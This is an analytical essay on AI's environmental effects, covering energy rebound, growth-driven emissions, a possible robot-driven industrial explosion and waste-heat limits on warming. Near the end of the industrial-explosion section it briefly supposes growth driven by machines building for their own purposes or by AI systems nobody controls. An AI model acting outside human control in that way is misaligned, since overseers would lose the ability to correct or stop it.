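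Suppose a delivery fleet burns 100 units of fuel a year and AI cuts the fuel needed for each delivery by 30 per cent. Assume for simplicity that fuel is the fleet's only cost, so the price of a delivery also falls by 30 per cent. Price elasticity measures how much customers respond to that fall. It is zero if they order no more than before, and one if they order just enough more to keep their total spending the same. For an elasticity *e*, the fleet burns 100 × 0.7^(1 − *e*) units a year.

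| Price elasticity | Change in deliveries | Total fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 70 |
| 0.5 | +20% | 84 |
| 1 | +43% | 100 |
| 1.5 | +71% | 120 |

Customers often take years to respond fully. In the first year they might order 20 per cent more, and fuel use would fall to 84 units. After ten years, shops might have given up their stockrooms, come to rely on daily deliveries and be ordering 71 per cent more. The fleet would then burn 120 units, even though each delivery still took 30 per cent less fuel than before.

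Real fleets also pay for drivers and vehicles. If fuel were a quarter of the total cost, the same fuel saving would lower the price by 7.5 per cent, and even at an elasticity of 1.5 the fleet would burn 79 units. This is why improvements to engines usually save fuel. AI may have a different effect because it can also replace labour. If it cut the total cost of a delivery by 30 per cent but the fuel per delivery by only 10 per cent, fuel use would rise to about 129 units at an elasticity of one.

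He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, applied similar reasoning to the United States. They estimated how much of each occupation's work AI could do, linked the occupations to energy use in commercial buildings, industry and freight, and ran 10,000 simulations with different efficiency gains and demand responses. In the simulations, full adoption cut the annual energy use of commercial buildings by about 64 terawatt-hours but raised that of industry by 366 and transport by 328. The sectors differ because cheaper manufacturing and freight lead to more goods and more journeys, while cheaper heating adds little demand for office space.

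The net increase was about 630 terawatt-hours, with a 90 per cent range of 150 to 1,200. That is 6 per cent of the energy these sectors use and more than three times the electricity that American data centres used in 2023. The comparison with data centres somewhat understates their energy use, because a gas plant burns about two units of fuel for each unit of electricity.

These results depend largely on the demand responses that He and colleagues assumed. Nobody has measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so they used figures from ride-hailing and older technologies, along with projections for self-driving cars. Some of those figures describe personal travel, which may respond to price quite differently from freight. Industry and transport have also adopted very little AI so far. The calculation is good evidence that effects outside data centres could be larger than those of the data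 centres themselves, but its estimates of their size are poorly supported.

Between 2015 and 2022 the work done by data centres grew by 340 per cent while their energy use grew by only 20 to 70 per cent, according to figures in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026). Energy per unit of work must therefore have fallen by more than 60 per cent, which offset most of the growth in work. AI has since made energy use grow faster. Enlit reports that the power needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double between 2025 and 2030.

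Several researchers call the growth in computing that follows efficiency gains a rebound. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) concludes that better chips and algorithms appear to have fuelled demand for computing, as developers used the gains to train stronger models. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) argues that training fewer large models might not reverse the trend, because companies could use the savings to adapt models, generate synthetic training data and serve more users. But companies also bought more computing because models became more useful and investors supplied the money, so not all of the growth is rebound. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know how much computing companies would have bought if efficiency gains had not lowered its price.

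### Economic growth and decoupling

AI could also raise emissions by making the whole economy grow faster. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a widely used model in which economic output causes emissions, emissions cause warming and warming reduces output. Without AI, annual growth in income per person slows to 1.8 per cent in the model. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, the rate is 2.1 per cent in the later part of the century. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, the rate reaches 4.1 per cent by 2100.

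The table gives the model's results for 2100 in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The avoided emissions are the difference between the total and the other published figures.

| | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Avoided by AI's uses | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| Extra economic activity | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Net change | +14.4 | +49.3 |
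| Total (61.8 without AI) | 76.2 | 111.1 |

The extra emissions would add 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the milder case and 0.8°C in the more severe one, bringing total warming in the latter to 4.2°C. To offset them, AI would have to cut emissions per unit of output across the world economy by about 28 per cent in the milder case and 90 per cent in the more severe one.

The figures for running AI are probably too high. Ye and colleagues put the AI sector's emissions around 2020 at 220 million tonnes, based on estimates for data centres of every kind, whereas de Vries-Gao's highest estimate for AI alone in 2025 is 80 million. But even if running AI emitted nothing, the other rows would still leave emissions 4.5 billion tonnes higher in one case and 8.9 billion in the other.

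The assumption about climate policy matters more. These results are based on a world carbon price that starts at 6 dollars a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 per cent a year, reaching only about 43 dollars in 2100. Under the model's optimal carbon tax, the industrial-revolution case reaches net zero emissions by 2100, and climate costs offset about 1 per cent of AI's economic benefits, compared with a quarter under the low carbon price. The IEA similarly concludes in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that growth from AI would raise energy demand less than proportionally and that policy and technology matter more.

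Even modest economic growth could cancel the IEA's savings. If AI's uses avoided 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 and data centres emitted 0.5 billion, the net saving would be 0.9 billion, or about 2.4 per cent of today's carbon dioxide emissions. An economy 2.4 per cent larger would cancel that saving if emissions rose in proportion to output. If emissions rose half as fast as output, the economy would have to be nearly 5 per cent larger. He and colleagues cite an optimistic range of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent for AI's contribution to productivity over a decade, so at that pace the savings could still exceed the emissions from growth. But the widespread adoption that produces the savings would also produce much of the growth, so it makes little sense to assume the savings without the growth.

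Emissions have grown more slowly than the world economy for decades, a pattern called relative decoupling. World output has more than doubled since 1990, while carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has risen by about two-thirds. Some rich countries have achieved absolute decoupling, in which emissions fall while the economy grows. Britain has roughly halved the emissions within its borders since 1990, though part of the fall came from buying more goods made abroad. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel (2023) counted emissions by what people consume, wherever the goods were made, and still found absolute decoupling in eleven high-income countries. At the rates those countries had achieved, cutting their emissions by 95 per cent would take more than 220 years on average.

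Emissions fall only if the carbon released per unit of output shrinks faster than output grows. Worldwide, this ratio has been shrinking by 1 to 2 per cent a year. In an economy growing at 4 per cent a year, it would have to shrink at least twice as fast to keep emissions level, and the much faster growth that some researchers expect from AI-directed industry would require a far faster decline. Large reductions have happened before. Ye and colleagues report that Sweden, which taxes carbon heavily, took 4 years to make a cut comparable to the 28 per cent one and 26 years to make one comparable to the 90 per cent one. It is much less certain that the whole world could do the same while its economy sped up.

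### Adding computing to World3

In *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model*, Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025) tried to model AI's long-term pollution with World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. That 1972 report warned that industrial growth could end in collapse. World3 simulates population, industry, farming, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. The researchers assigned a share of industrial output to AI, estimated the resulting carbon and electronic waste, and added these to the model's stock of long-lived pollution. They then compared this version with the standard scenario, in which growth ends in collapse as resources run out.

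With AI included, pollution peaked later and 4 per cent higher than in the standard scenario, and was 45 per cent higher in 2100. The 2100 difference is large in percentage terms because pollution in the standard scenario had by then fallen well below its peak, so the extra amount was modest. Humanity's ecological footprint, which adds up the land needed for crops, for cities and for absorbing pollution, was about 11 per cent larger in 2100.

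Guliyeva and colleagues added a source of pollution to World3 and left out any savings from AI, so the model was bound to show more pollution. They also left out any effect on productivity, land or resource use, and they say that their inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten. The work, which they present as a proof of concept, shows that researchers can represent computing in World3, but it gives no reason to expect 4 or 45 per cent in reality.

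### Is warming AI's main lethal danger?

Nolan makes the much stronger claim that AI will kill people through the heat it helps cause rather than through hostile machines. The essay describes an overtaxed grid "leaving us to cook alive in sweltering darkness".

Data centres' own emissions would cause little warming this century. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If data centres emitted 500 million tonnes every year until 2100, the total would be about 37 billion tonnes, which would cause less than 0.02°C of warming. At 1.6 billion tonnes a year, the top of the range from Stern and colleagues, the warming would be about 0.05°C.

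The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that, under a high-emissions scenario, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one additional death by 2100. At that rate, AI's emissions in 2025 would eventually cause roughly 7,000 to 18,000 deaths, and those of all data centres about 41,000. These figures are very uncertain and don't count the emissions that AI prevents, but they suggest that even the small amount of warming from a single year's emissions could kill thousands of people, a serious harm though far short of human extinction.

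The extra 0.8°C in Ye and colleagues' industrial-revolution case would be much deadlier, but it would come from a far larger economy, weak climate policy and decades of growth, rather than from the data centres now under construction. Whether even extreme warming could cause human extinction is a separate question. To show that warming is AI's main lethal danger, Nolan would also have to compare it with the danger from AI systems that people can't control. The essay dismisses that danger without estimating it.

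## How AI could make physical production grow much faster

In the fastest-growing case that Ye and colleagues modelled, income per person grows by 4.1 per cent a year and doubles in about 17 years. Some researchers think an industrial explosion could double physical production every year. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI, has described how this might happen. Such growth would affect the environment more than a rise in income, because mines, smelters and power stations do far more environmental damage per dollar than most services.

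In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that production doesn't already grow this fast because companies can order more machines but can't manufacture more workers, so extra factories would stand idle. If robots could do all the work, factories could make the workers too, and industry could use its output to build more factories and the robots to run them.

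### From directed workers to self-copying machines

Forethought expects AI to overtake humans at desk work before robots can match them at manual work, so at first AI systems would direct human manual workers, perhaps through headsets. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would get about twice as much done, better-run companies would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Together these gains would raise output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

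The threefold gain from better-run companies looks too high. In the technical article *The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, Binder reports that a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than an average one. He estimates that AI could close only about a third of such gaps, since the rest reflects things like location and pricing. That would raise output by roughly a sixth. AI might manage factories better than any human does, but nobody has shown that this could triple their output.

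In the next stage, robots would build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants they need. These robots would include robotic arms, driverless diggers and automated machine tools, and most would not look like people.

Machines might eventually become very small, which would make them quicker to build, partly because small things have more surface for their mass and can take in materials faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations take about six weeks. Forethought therefore treats days or weeks as a reasonable limit on how fast robots could double. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, call the last stage atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for weekly doubling. Animals show that complicated things with brains can multiply quickly, but fruit flies can't do industrial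 work such as smelting steel, and nobody has built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

### Two estimates of the first doubling time

Forethought uses two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots could double with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct them. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. Forethought reports that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing's value added that year at $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $579 billion of fixed assets for hotels and other accommodation, so manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion.

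The slip doesn't change the result because only the ratio matters. Factories that produce $2.6 trillion a year need about two years to produce $5.4 trillion. If new equipment were used as soon as it was finished, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years. But manufacturing's output includes food and medicines, which can't become factories, and the capital figure excludes the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Forethought expects AI management to make the doubling two to four times faster, which brings it to a year or less. This assumes the same kind of large management gains as the tenfold estimate.

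The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to repay its own cost:

*payback time = cost of the robot ÷ yearly wages it replaces*

Forethought prints this fraction upside down, but its results follow the correct version. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It saves about $263,000 in wages a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A $100,000 robot would take about four and a half months, close to the five months in Forethought's simplest calculation.

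But the time a robot takes to earn its price understates the time needed to build another one, because robots need other machines to work with and the wages they could replace would fall as robots became plentiful. Forethought allows for limits like these by lengthening the estimate to one or two years. It then shortens the estimate to about a year, because AI would also replace the human engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. Forethought gives this method less weight than the factory comparison.

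### How fast a whole economy could copy itself

Binder's estimate covers the supply chain, which Forethought's factory comparison leaves out. It is also about a year, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method.

He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery. Other government data show how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. In an economy with a single product, the fastest possible growth rate would be:

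*growth rate = (yearly output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out equipment) ÷ capital*

*The AI industrial explosion, part 1* solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, plus two more for robots and computing. The solution is a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, with much more machinery and metal production than today's economy and far fewer consumer services. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions.

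| Assumptions | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as they are now | 1.1 |
| Robots and computing replace workers at a cost | 1.2 |
| Factories also run as hard as in a national emergency | 0.9 |
| Construction delays and costlier mining added | 1.2 |
| People also consume part of the output | 2.2 |

Robot prices have surprisingly little effect on growth. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, the economy would double in just over two years with factories run as they are now. Energy matters more, since replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

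The third article in the series allows production methods to change and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Automated factories would need no offices, and equipment could be cheaper and less durable, because a fast-growing economy would soon outgrow it. Some old methods would make sense again. A 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap.

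The fastest of these estimates leave out most environmental protections. Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, which would include the wait for environmental permits, and he chooses old production methods by cost without counting their pollution. If a government kept strict pollution rules, its economy would grow more slowly, though perhaps still very fast by today's standards.

### Why the first doubling takes longest

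Manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought made its estimates in 2025. Doubling that number would add almost nothing to world production. Ten doublings would bring it to about 100 million, equal to about 3 per cent of the human workforce. If robots could be built only by other robots and their number doubled every year, it might take a decade for them to make much difference to production.

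Existing factories could shorten the wait by building the early robots. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 2*, Binder considers a simple case in which the United States invests 13 per cent of its output in automated industry every year, and total output doubles in about five years. If it invests only 0.1 per cent, output still doubles in about twelve years, because compounding makes up for most of the smaller start.

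His fuller model tracks 71 industries and keeps people's consumption from falling. Machinery and metal production double within months because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. They take about four years to double and about two more to double again. With slower construction and less saving, the first doubling could take nearly seven years.

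The number of robots in this model passes 20 million around the fourth year. Binder compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers could be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. That estimate assumes a sudden surge in demand, so it is about how many robots companies might be able to make if they tried very hard, and is not a forecast of sales.

### Why growth might speed up, and what delays do to it

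Most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. If robots and the factories that make them cost half as much, the same industry could build twice as many in a year, and the growth rate would double. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production must double to halve costs. They include about three doublings for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals, and one-fifth of a doubling for computer chips, an extreme case. Forethought suggests one to five doublings for robots.

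If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each and the three after that only three months each. Nine doublings would take a little over five years instead of nine. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so something must eventually slow growth.

Forethought calculates that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before energy ran short. That requires experience to keep cutting costs through about thirty doublings, far more than anyone has measured in most industries. It also requires every necessary kind of equipment to improve, and Forethought acknowledges that one kind that improves slowly could hold back the rest.

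Construction time is a more definite obstacle. Money and materials tied up in an unfinished factory produce nothing. Binder describes the effect with a simple equation, in which *g* is the actual growth rate, *k* is the rate without delays, and *τ* is the delay in years:

*g = k × e^(−gτ)*

If an economy would double every year without construction delays, a six-month delay would lengthen its doubling time to about 1.3 years. If better technology then made equipment ten times as productive, the economy would double every five weeks without delays, but it would take nearly four months with the same six-month delay. Cheaper robots therefore help less and less unless construction also gets quicker. This makes Forethought's doubling time of less than a day hard to believe for anything like today's industry, though very small machines might take much less time to build.

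### Nine doublings from today to 10,000 terawatts

Forethought expects energy, rather than materials, to set the final limit on the number of robots. It estimates that roughly 200,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth (a more exact figure is 174,000). Five per cent of the 200,000 is 10,000 terawatts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so that much power could run 100 trillion robots as efficient as people, or more than 12,000 for every person alive.

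That number of robots is high. Binder assumes that each robot uses about 1,000 watts, which would cut the total to 10 trillion even if mines and factories needed no energy of their own. The 10,000 terawatts matter more for the environment than the number of robots, because that is about 500 times as much energy as industry uses today, however many robots it powers.

Growth of that size takes only about nine doublings, since doubling 20 terawatts nine times gives 10,240. The time needed depends on the pace.

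| Pace of growth in energy use | Time from 20 to 10,000 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 2.3 per cent a year | about 270 years |
| 30 per cent a year | about 24 years |
| First doubling in four years, then one every two | about 20 years |
| One doubling a year | about 9 years |
| One a year at first, twice as fast after every three | about 5 years |

The 20-year figure is only a rough guide, because it extends Binder's model for the United States to the whole world and assumes that the model's later pace continues. None of the rows includes limits from heat, land or minerals, which could stop growth well before 10,000 terawatts.

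Fast growth would also leave little time to react. If energy use doubled every year, it would be only about an eighth of its final level three years before reaching it. A government that noticed a problem then and took three years to pass a law would be regulating an industry eight times as large. Growth that speeds up as the economy gets bigger would leave even less time. An analysis of long-run economic history published by Open Philanthropy concludes that any system with this kind of growth is "inherently unstable" and could collapse if the economy crossed environmental thresholds.

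### Economic models of explosive growth

Economists usually study output in dollars rather than tonnes or watts. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu both define explosive growth as 30 per cent a year for the world economy, about ten times its recent rate. At that pace output doubles every two to three years. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains and criticises both works. It starts from a standard equation for output *Y*:

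*Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*

Here *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is technology, and *α* measures how strongly output responds to capital. When *α* is less than one, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. But if AI can do the workers' jobs, labour becomes another kind of capital that companies can build. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, so growth no longer has to slow for lack of people.

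AI researchers could also make growth accelerate by improving technology. Erdil and Besiroglu use an earlier estimate of the returns to research, under which doubling research effort raises technology by about 25 per cent. If *α* is 0.68, doubling capital, including AI workers and researchers, multiplies output by 1.6 directly and by another 1.25 through better technology, so output doubles. If *α* is higher, each doubling of capital more than doubles output, and growth keeps accelerating.

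The Foundation objects that such results depend on these numbers being almost exactly right, and that if returns are slightly lower, growth fades instead of exploding. It cites research showing that ideas are getting harder to find, with American research productivity halving about every 13 years, and doubts that returns to research would hold up as AI multiplied the number of researchers. It expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 per cent a year lasting long.

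These are good reasons to distrust precise forecasts from the equation, but they apply less to Binder's calculation. It leaves out research and uses the materials and equipment that particular industries need rather than a single figure for all capital. But he assumes that an industry a hundred times larger could use nearly the same inputs per unit of output, apart from more expensive mining and fuels. That assumption becomes less plausible with each doubling.

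Physical output could also grow faster than output measured in dollars. If factories made ten times as many goods at a tenth of the price, their revenue would stay the same, while people kept paying more for scarce human services. Many economists expect this effect to hold down GDP growth, but it would not reduce the ore, fuel and land that the factories used. Even a convincing argument against 30 per cent GDP growth would therefore not rule out an industrial explosion.

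### What could slow or stop it

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task and move to where they were needed. Twentyfold growth would cover only the first four of the nine doublings, up to about 400 terawatts, but Binder expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

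Slow construction could lengthen each doubling. Most factories take one or two years to build, while Binder assumes that robot crews working day and night could finish them in three to six months. He cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built in 168 days. One fast project doesn't show that every mine, dam and chip factory could be built as quickly, particularly if thousands of builders wanted the same cranes and transformers at once.

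Readers of Binder's first article argued that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, since making them takes specialised equipment with long delivery times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could afford to spend far more on expanding their supply. But chips could still limit growth if their supply can't be expanded quickly, so his argument is stronger over ten years than over two. Among raw materials, he expects a real shortage only of oil, with cheap reserves running out once the economy has grown severalfold.

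*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, a post on technosphere.blog, raises a broader physical objection. It argues that explosive growth of AI can't produce explosive economic growth, because computing always turns energy into heat and efficiency gains encourage more computing. Energy must limit growth eventually, but the post gives no figures, so its argument can't show whether the limit comes after one doubling or nine.

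Governments could also forbid or restrict automated industry. Binder thinks regulation would slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed automated industry would become vastly richer than those that didn't. Binder may be underestimating how much control governments would have. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so countries that agreed on limits could enforce them partly through those companies. But the agreement would have to last even though the reward for breaking it would be very large.

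Weak demand may be the most interesting objection. A commenter on Binder's first article asked who would buy a car every other day. The Foundation argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse. It compares the result to China's empty new cities. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that countries and companies would reinvest heavily to keep up with their rivals.

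Tenfold growth takes only three or four doublings and would require about 200 terawatts at today's energy use per unit of output. Ordinary human wants could plausibly drive growth that far. Reaching 10,000 terawatts would take another fiftyfold increase, and most of the demand would have to come from something else, such as an arms race, enormous computing projects or machines that build for purposes of their own. There would therefore be more reason to stop growth early in an economy under human control than in one driven by military rivalry or by AI systems that nobody controls.

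### Robots and power supplies in 2026

Binder's calculations show what could happen if machines could do all the work. An Effective Altruism Forum member who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the calculations reveal very little about how likely this is. Binder says current AI is not close to doing everything people can do, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job.

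Robots have become cheaper and more capable. Current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. These prices already fit Binder's assumptions, but he also assumes that robots can replace skilled workers around the clock, and low prices don't show that they can.

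The growth of data centres is some evidence of how quickly industry can expand. Epoch AI reports that data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling every year. This presumably refers to those built for AI, since the IEA found that electricity use by all data centres grew by 17 per cent in 2025. But human workers build these sites using chips and turbines from existing factories, and the IEA says chips and turbines are now in short supply. AI companies can keep doubling their power use for a few years by buying a larger share of what those factories make, whereas an industrial explosion would require the number of factories to multiply.

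## Waste heat as a limit on energy use

An industry that used 10,000 terawatts would heat the planet even if it ran entirely on clean power, because nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. In 1969, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned that, at the growth rates of the time, heat from human energy use would become comparable to the energy arriving from the Sun in less than two centuries. Several recent papers apply similar reasoning to AI. Their basic physics is undisputed, but the time limits they derive from it range from 6.5 years to about 1,000 years.

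### From used energy to a warmer planet

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine gives off most of its fuel's energy as heat straight away, and the rest moves the car until friction and the brakes turn that into heat too. Waste heat therefore includes energy that did useful work as well as energy lost through inefficiency. The exceptions, such as city light that shines into space, are far too small to matter. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025), a study of how long planets can support technological societies, treats waste heat as equal to energy use.

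A cup of tea cools by warming the air and the table. Earth has only vacuum around it, so it can lose heat only by radiating it away, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of a surface radiates at a temperature of *T* kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), where *σ* is a constant of nature:

*radiated power = σ × T⁴*

Earth's temperature settles where the heat it loses equals the heat it gains. It absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, which a bare surface would radiate at 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The real surface averages about 288 kelvin, or 15°C, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat leaving the ground and send part of it back. Balbi and Lingam assume that the share of heat that escapes stays the same as the planet warms. If people add *Q* watts of waste heat per square metre, the surface then has to warm by:

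*warming = 288 × [(1 + Q ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]*

Warming from waste heat stays fairly small because the heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A rise of 1 per cent in that temperature, about 3°C, lets Earth shed about 4 per cent more heat.

Waste heat also differs from carbon dioxide in how long it keeps heating the planet. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so steady emissions accumulate and cause ever more warming. Waste heat from steady energy use causes a fixed amount of warming once the ocean has adjusted, and the extra heating would stop as soon as people switched the machines off.

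### Greenhouse gases now heat the planet far more

Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*, put Earth's energy imbalance at an average of 1.12 watts per square metre over 2013–2025, up from 0.79 over 2006–2018. Without human influence, the imbalance would be close to zero. They attribute the increase to greenhouse gases and to falling aerosol pollution, which reflects sunlight. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026), each year the ocean has absorbed about eighteen times as much energy as people use.

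The imbalance is about twenty-eight times humanity's waste heat. The gap is wider for a data centre on today's grids, where the carbon dioxide from generating its electricity heats the planet about fifty times as much over a century as the energy does. Generating one kilowatt-hour emits 396 grams of carbon dioxide, at the IEA's average for data centres. On standard estimates of how much heat the gas traps and how long it lasts, that amount traps about 570 million joules over a century. The kilowatt-hour itself releases 3.6 million joules when a data centre uses it, and a coal or gas plant gives off perhaps twice that in generating it.

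### Which energy sources add heat

Burning coal, splitting uranium or fusing deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen that most fusion designs would use as fuel) adds heat to the planet by releasing energy that would otherwise stay stored in the fuel. Fusion would produce no carbon dioxide, so it could solve the greenhouse problem but not the waste-heat problem.

A shortage of fuel would not prevent this. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the deuterium in the oceans holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. By its figures, at 10,000 terawatts the coal, oil and gas would last about two years and the deuterium about 50 million years. An economy of that size would have to run mainly on sunlight or nuclear energy, and if it ran on fusion, heat would limit it long before fuel did.

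Solar power mostly redirects heat instead of adding more. Sunlight warms the ground it strikes. A solar panel first turns some of that light into electricity, which then becomes heat wherever someone uses it. Wind and hydropower also draw on energy that the Sun has already delivered.

Solar panels are dark, so they absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power, because Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight. Real panels are much less efficient, so the heat they add for each unit of electricity depends strongly on how much light the ground beneath them reflects. A panel might reflect 10 per cent of the light and turn 20 per cent into electricity. On grassland that reflects 20 per cent, it would absorb an extra 10 per cent of the light, adding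 half a unit of heat for each unit of electricity. On pale desert that reflects 35 per cent, it would add 1.25 units. A nuclear power station adds about three units, since it turns only a third of its heat into electricity.

Solar power would therefore let an economy grow further before it overheated the planet, especially if the panels stood on dark ground or floated on the sea, but it would need an enormous area. The formula gives about 27°C of warming if the whole globe were covered in panels that reflected no sunlight.

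### How much 10,000 terawatts would warm the planet

Balbi and Lingam's formula leaves out climate feedbacks, the changes that warming sets off. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Climate scientists usually express the combined effect as the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Since a doubling traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, each extra watt per square metre would cause about 0.76°C of warming, compared with 0.3°C without feedbacks.

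The table applies both figures to waste heat and assumes all the energy comes from fuels. The ranges in brackets reflect the likely range for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

| Energy use, terawatts | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (today) | 0.04 | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 510 | 1 | 0.3°C | 0.8°C (0.6–1.0) |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1.2°C | 3°C (2.5–4) |
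| 10,000 | 20 | 5.8°C | 15°C (12–20) |

Waste heat from a hundredfold increase in energy use, to 2,000 terawatts, would warm the planet about as much as doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. The planetary boundary for climate change is a radiative forcing of 1 watt per square metre. Waste heat alone would reach that limit at 510 terawatts, which is fewer than five doublings of today's energy use.

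The 15°C figure is a long extrapolation. Scientists have estimated the sensitivity from about a degree of recent warming, from past climates and from models, and nobody can be confident that it holds so far from today's conditions. The water-vapour feedback tends to strengthen as the planet warms, while the ice feedback weakens as the ice melts away. The true figure could lie well outside the range in the table. Even without feedbacks, the warming would be 5.8°C, about as much as the world warmed at the end of the last ice age, and greenhouse warming would add to this.

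Heat from factories would also be less evenly spread than global averages imply. If all 10,000 terawatts were released on land, the average there would be 67 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations in which industrial regions of America and Europe released 1.2 watts per square metre in 2100. The formula gave 0.36°C of warming in those regions, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

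### How soon steady growth would reach the limit

In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes that energy use keeps growing by 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to the historical rate and multiplies energy use by ten each century. At this rate, in just over 400 years, human energy use would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the surface would be hot enough to boil water.

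Murphy offers this as proof that such growth must stop, not as a forecast. He writes that it's "not plausible" for the economy to grow until waste heat becomes a real concern, because population growth is slowing and fossil fuels, which made past growth possible, will run down within decades. His estimate that waste heat is now about a tenth of Earth's energy imbalance is too high, because he divides the waste heat by the area of Earth's disc but compares it with an imbalance averaged over the whole surface, which has four times the area.

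Balbi and Lingam ask how long a planet could stay habitable if energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year. Their first threshold is 6°C of warming, which might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological modelling they cite. Their second is about 42°C, at which so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet could start losing its oceans to space. They conclude that habitable conditions would end within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth.

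Balbi and Lingam start from 1800, when people used about 0.7 terawatts. From there, annual growth of 1 per cent reaches the 6°C threshold, at almost exactly 10,000 terawatts, after about 960 years and the 42°C threshold after nearly 1,200. Starting from today's 20 terawatts, the same growth takes about 620 and 840 years. Balbi and Lingam regard their times as upper limits because they leave out feedbacks.

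The table shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from 20 terawatts and treats all energy as new heat. Without feedbacks, reaching the boiling temperatures in the table would require about 220,000 terawatts.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 510 terawatts | Years to 10,000 terawatts | Years to boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent a year | 320 | 620 | 930 |
| 2.3 per cent a year | 140 | 270 | 400 |
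| 15 per cent a year | 22 | 41 | 62 |
| Doubling every year | 5 | 9 | 13 |

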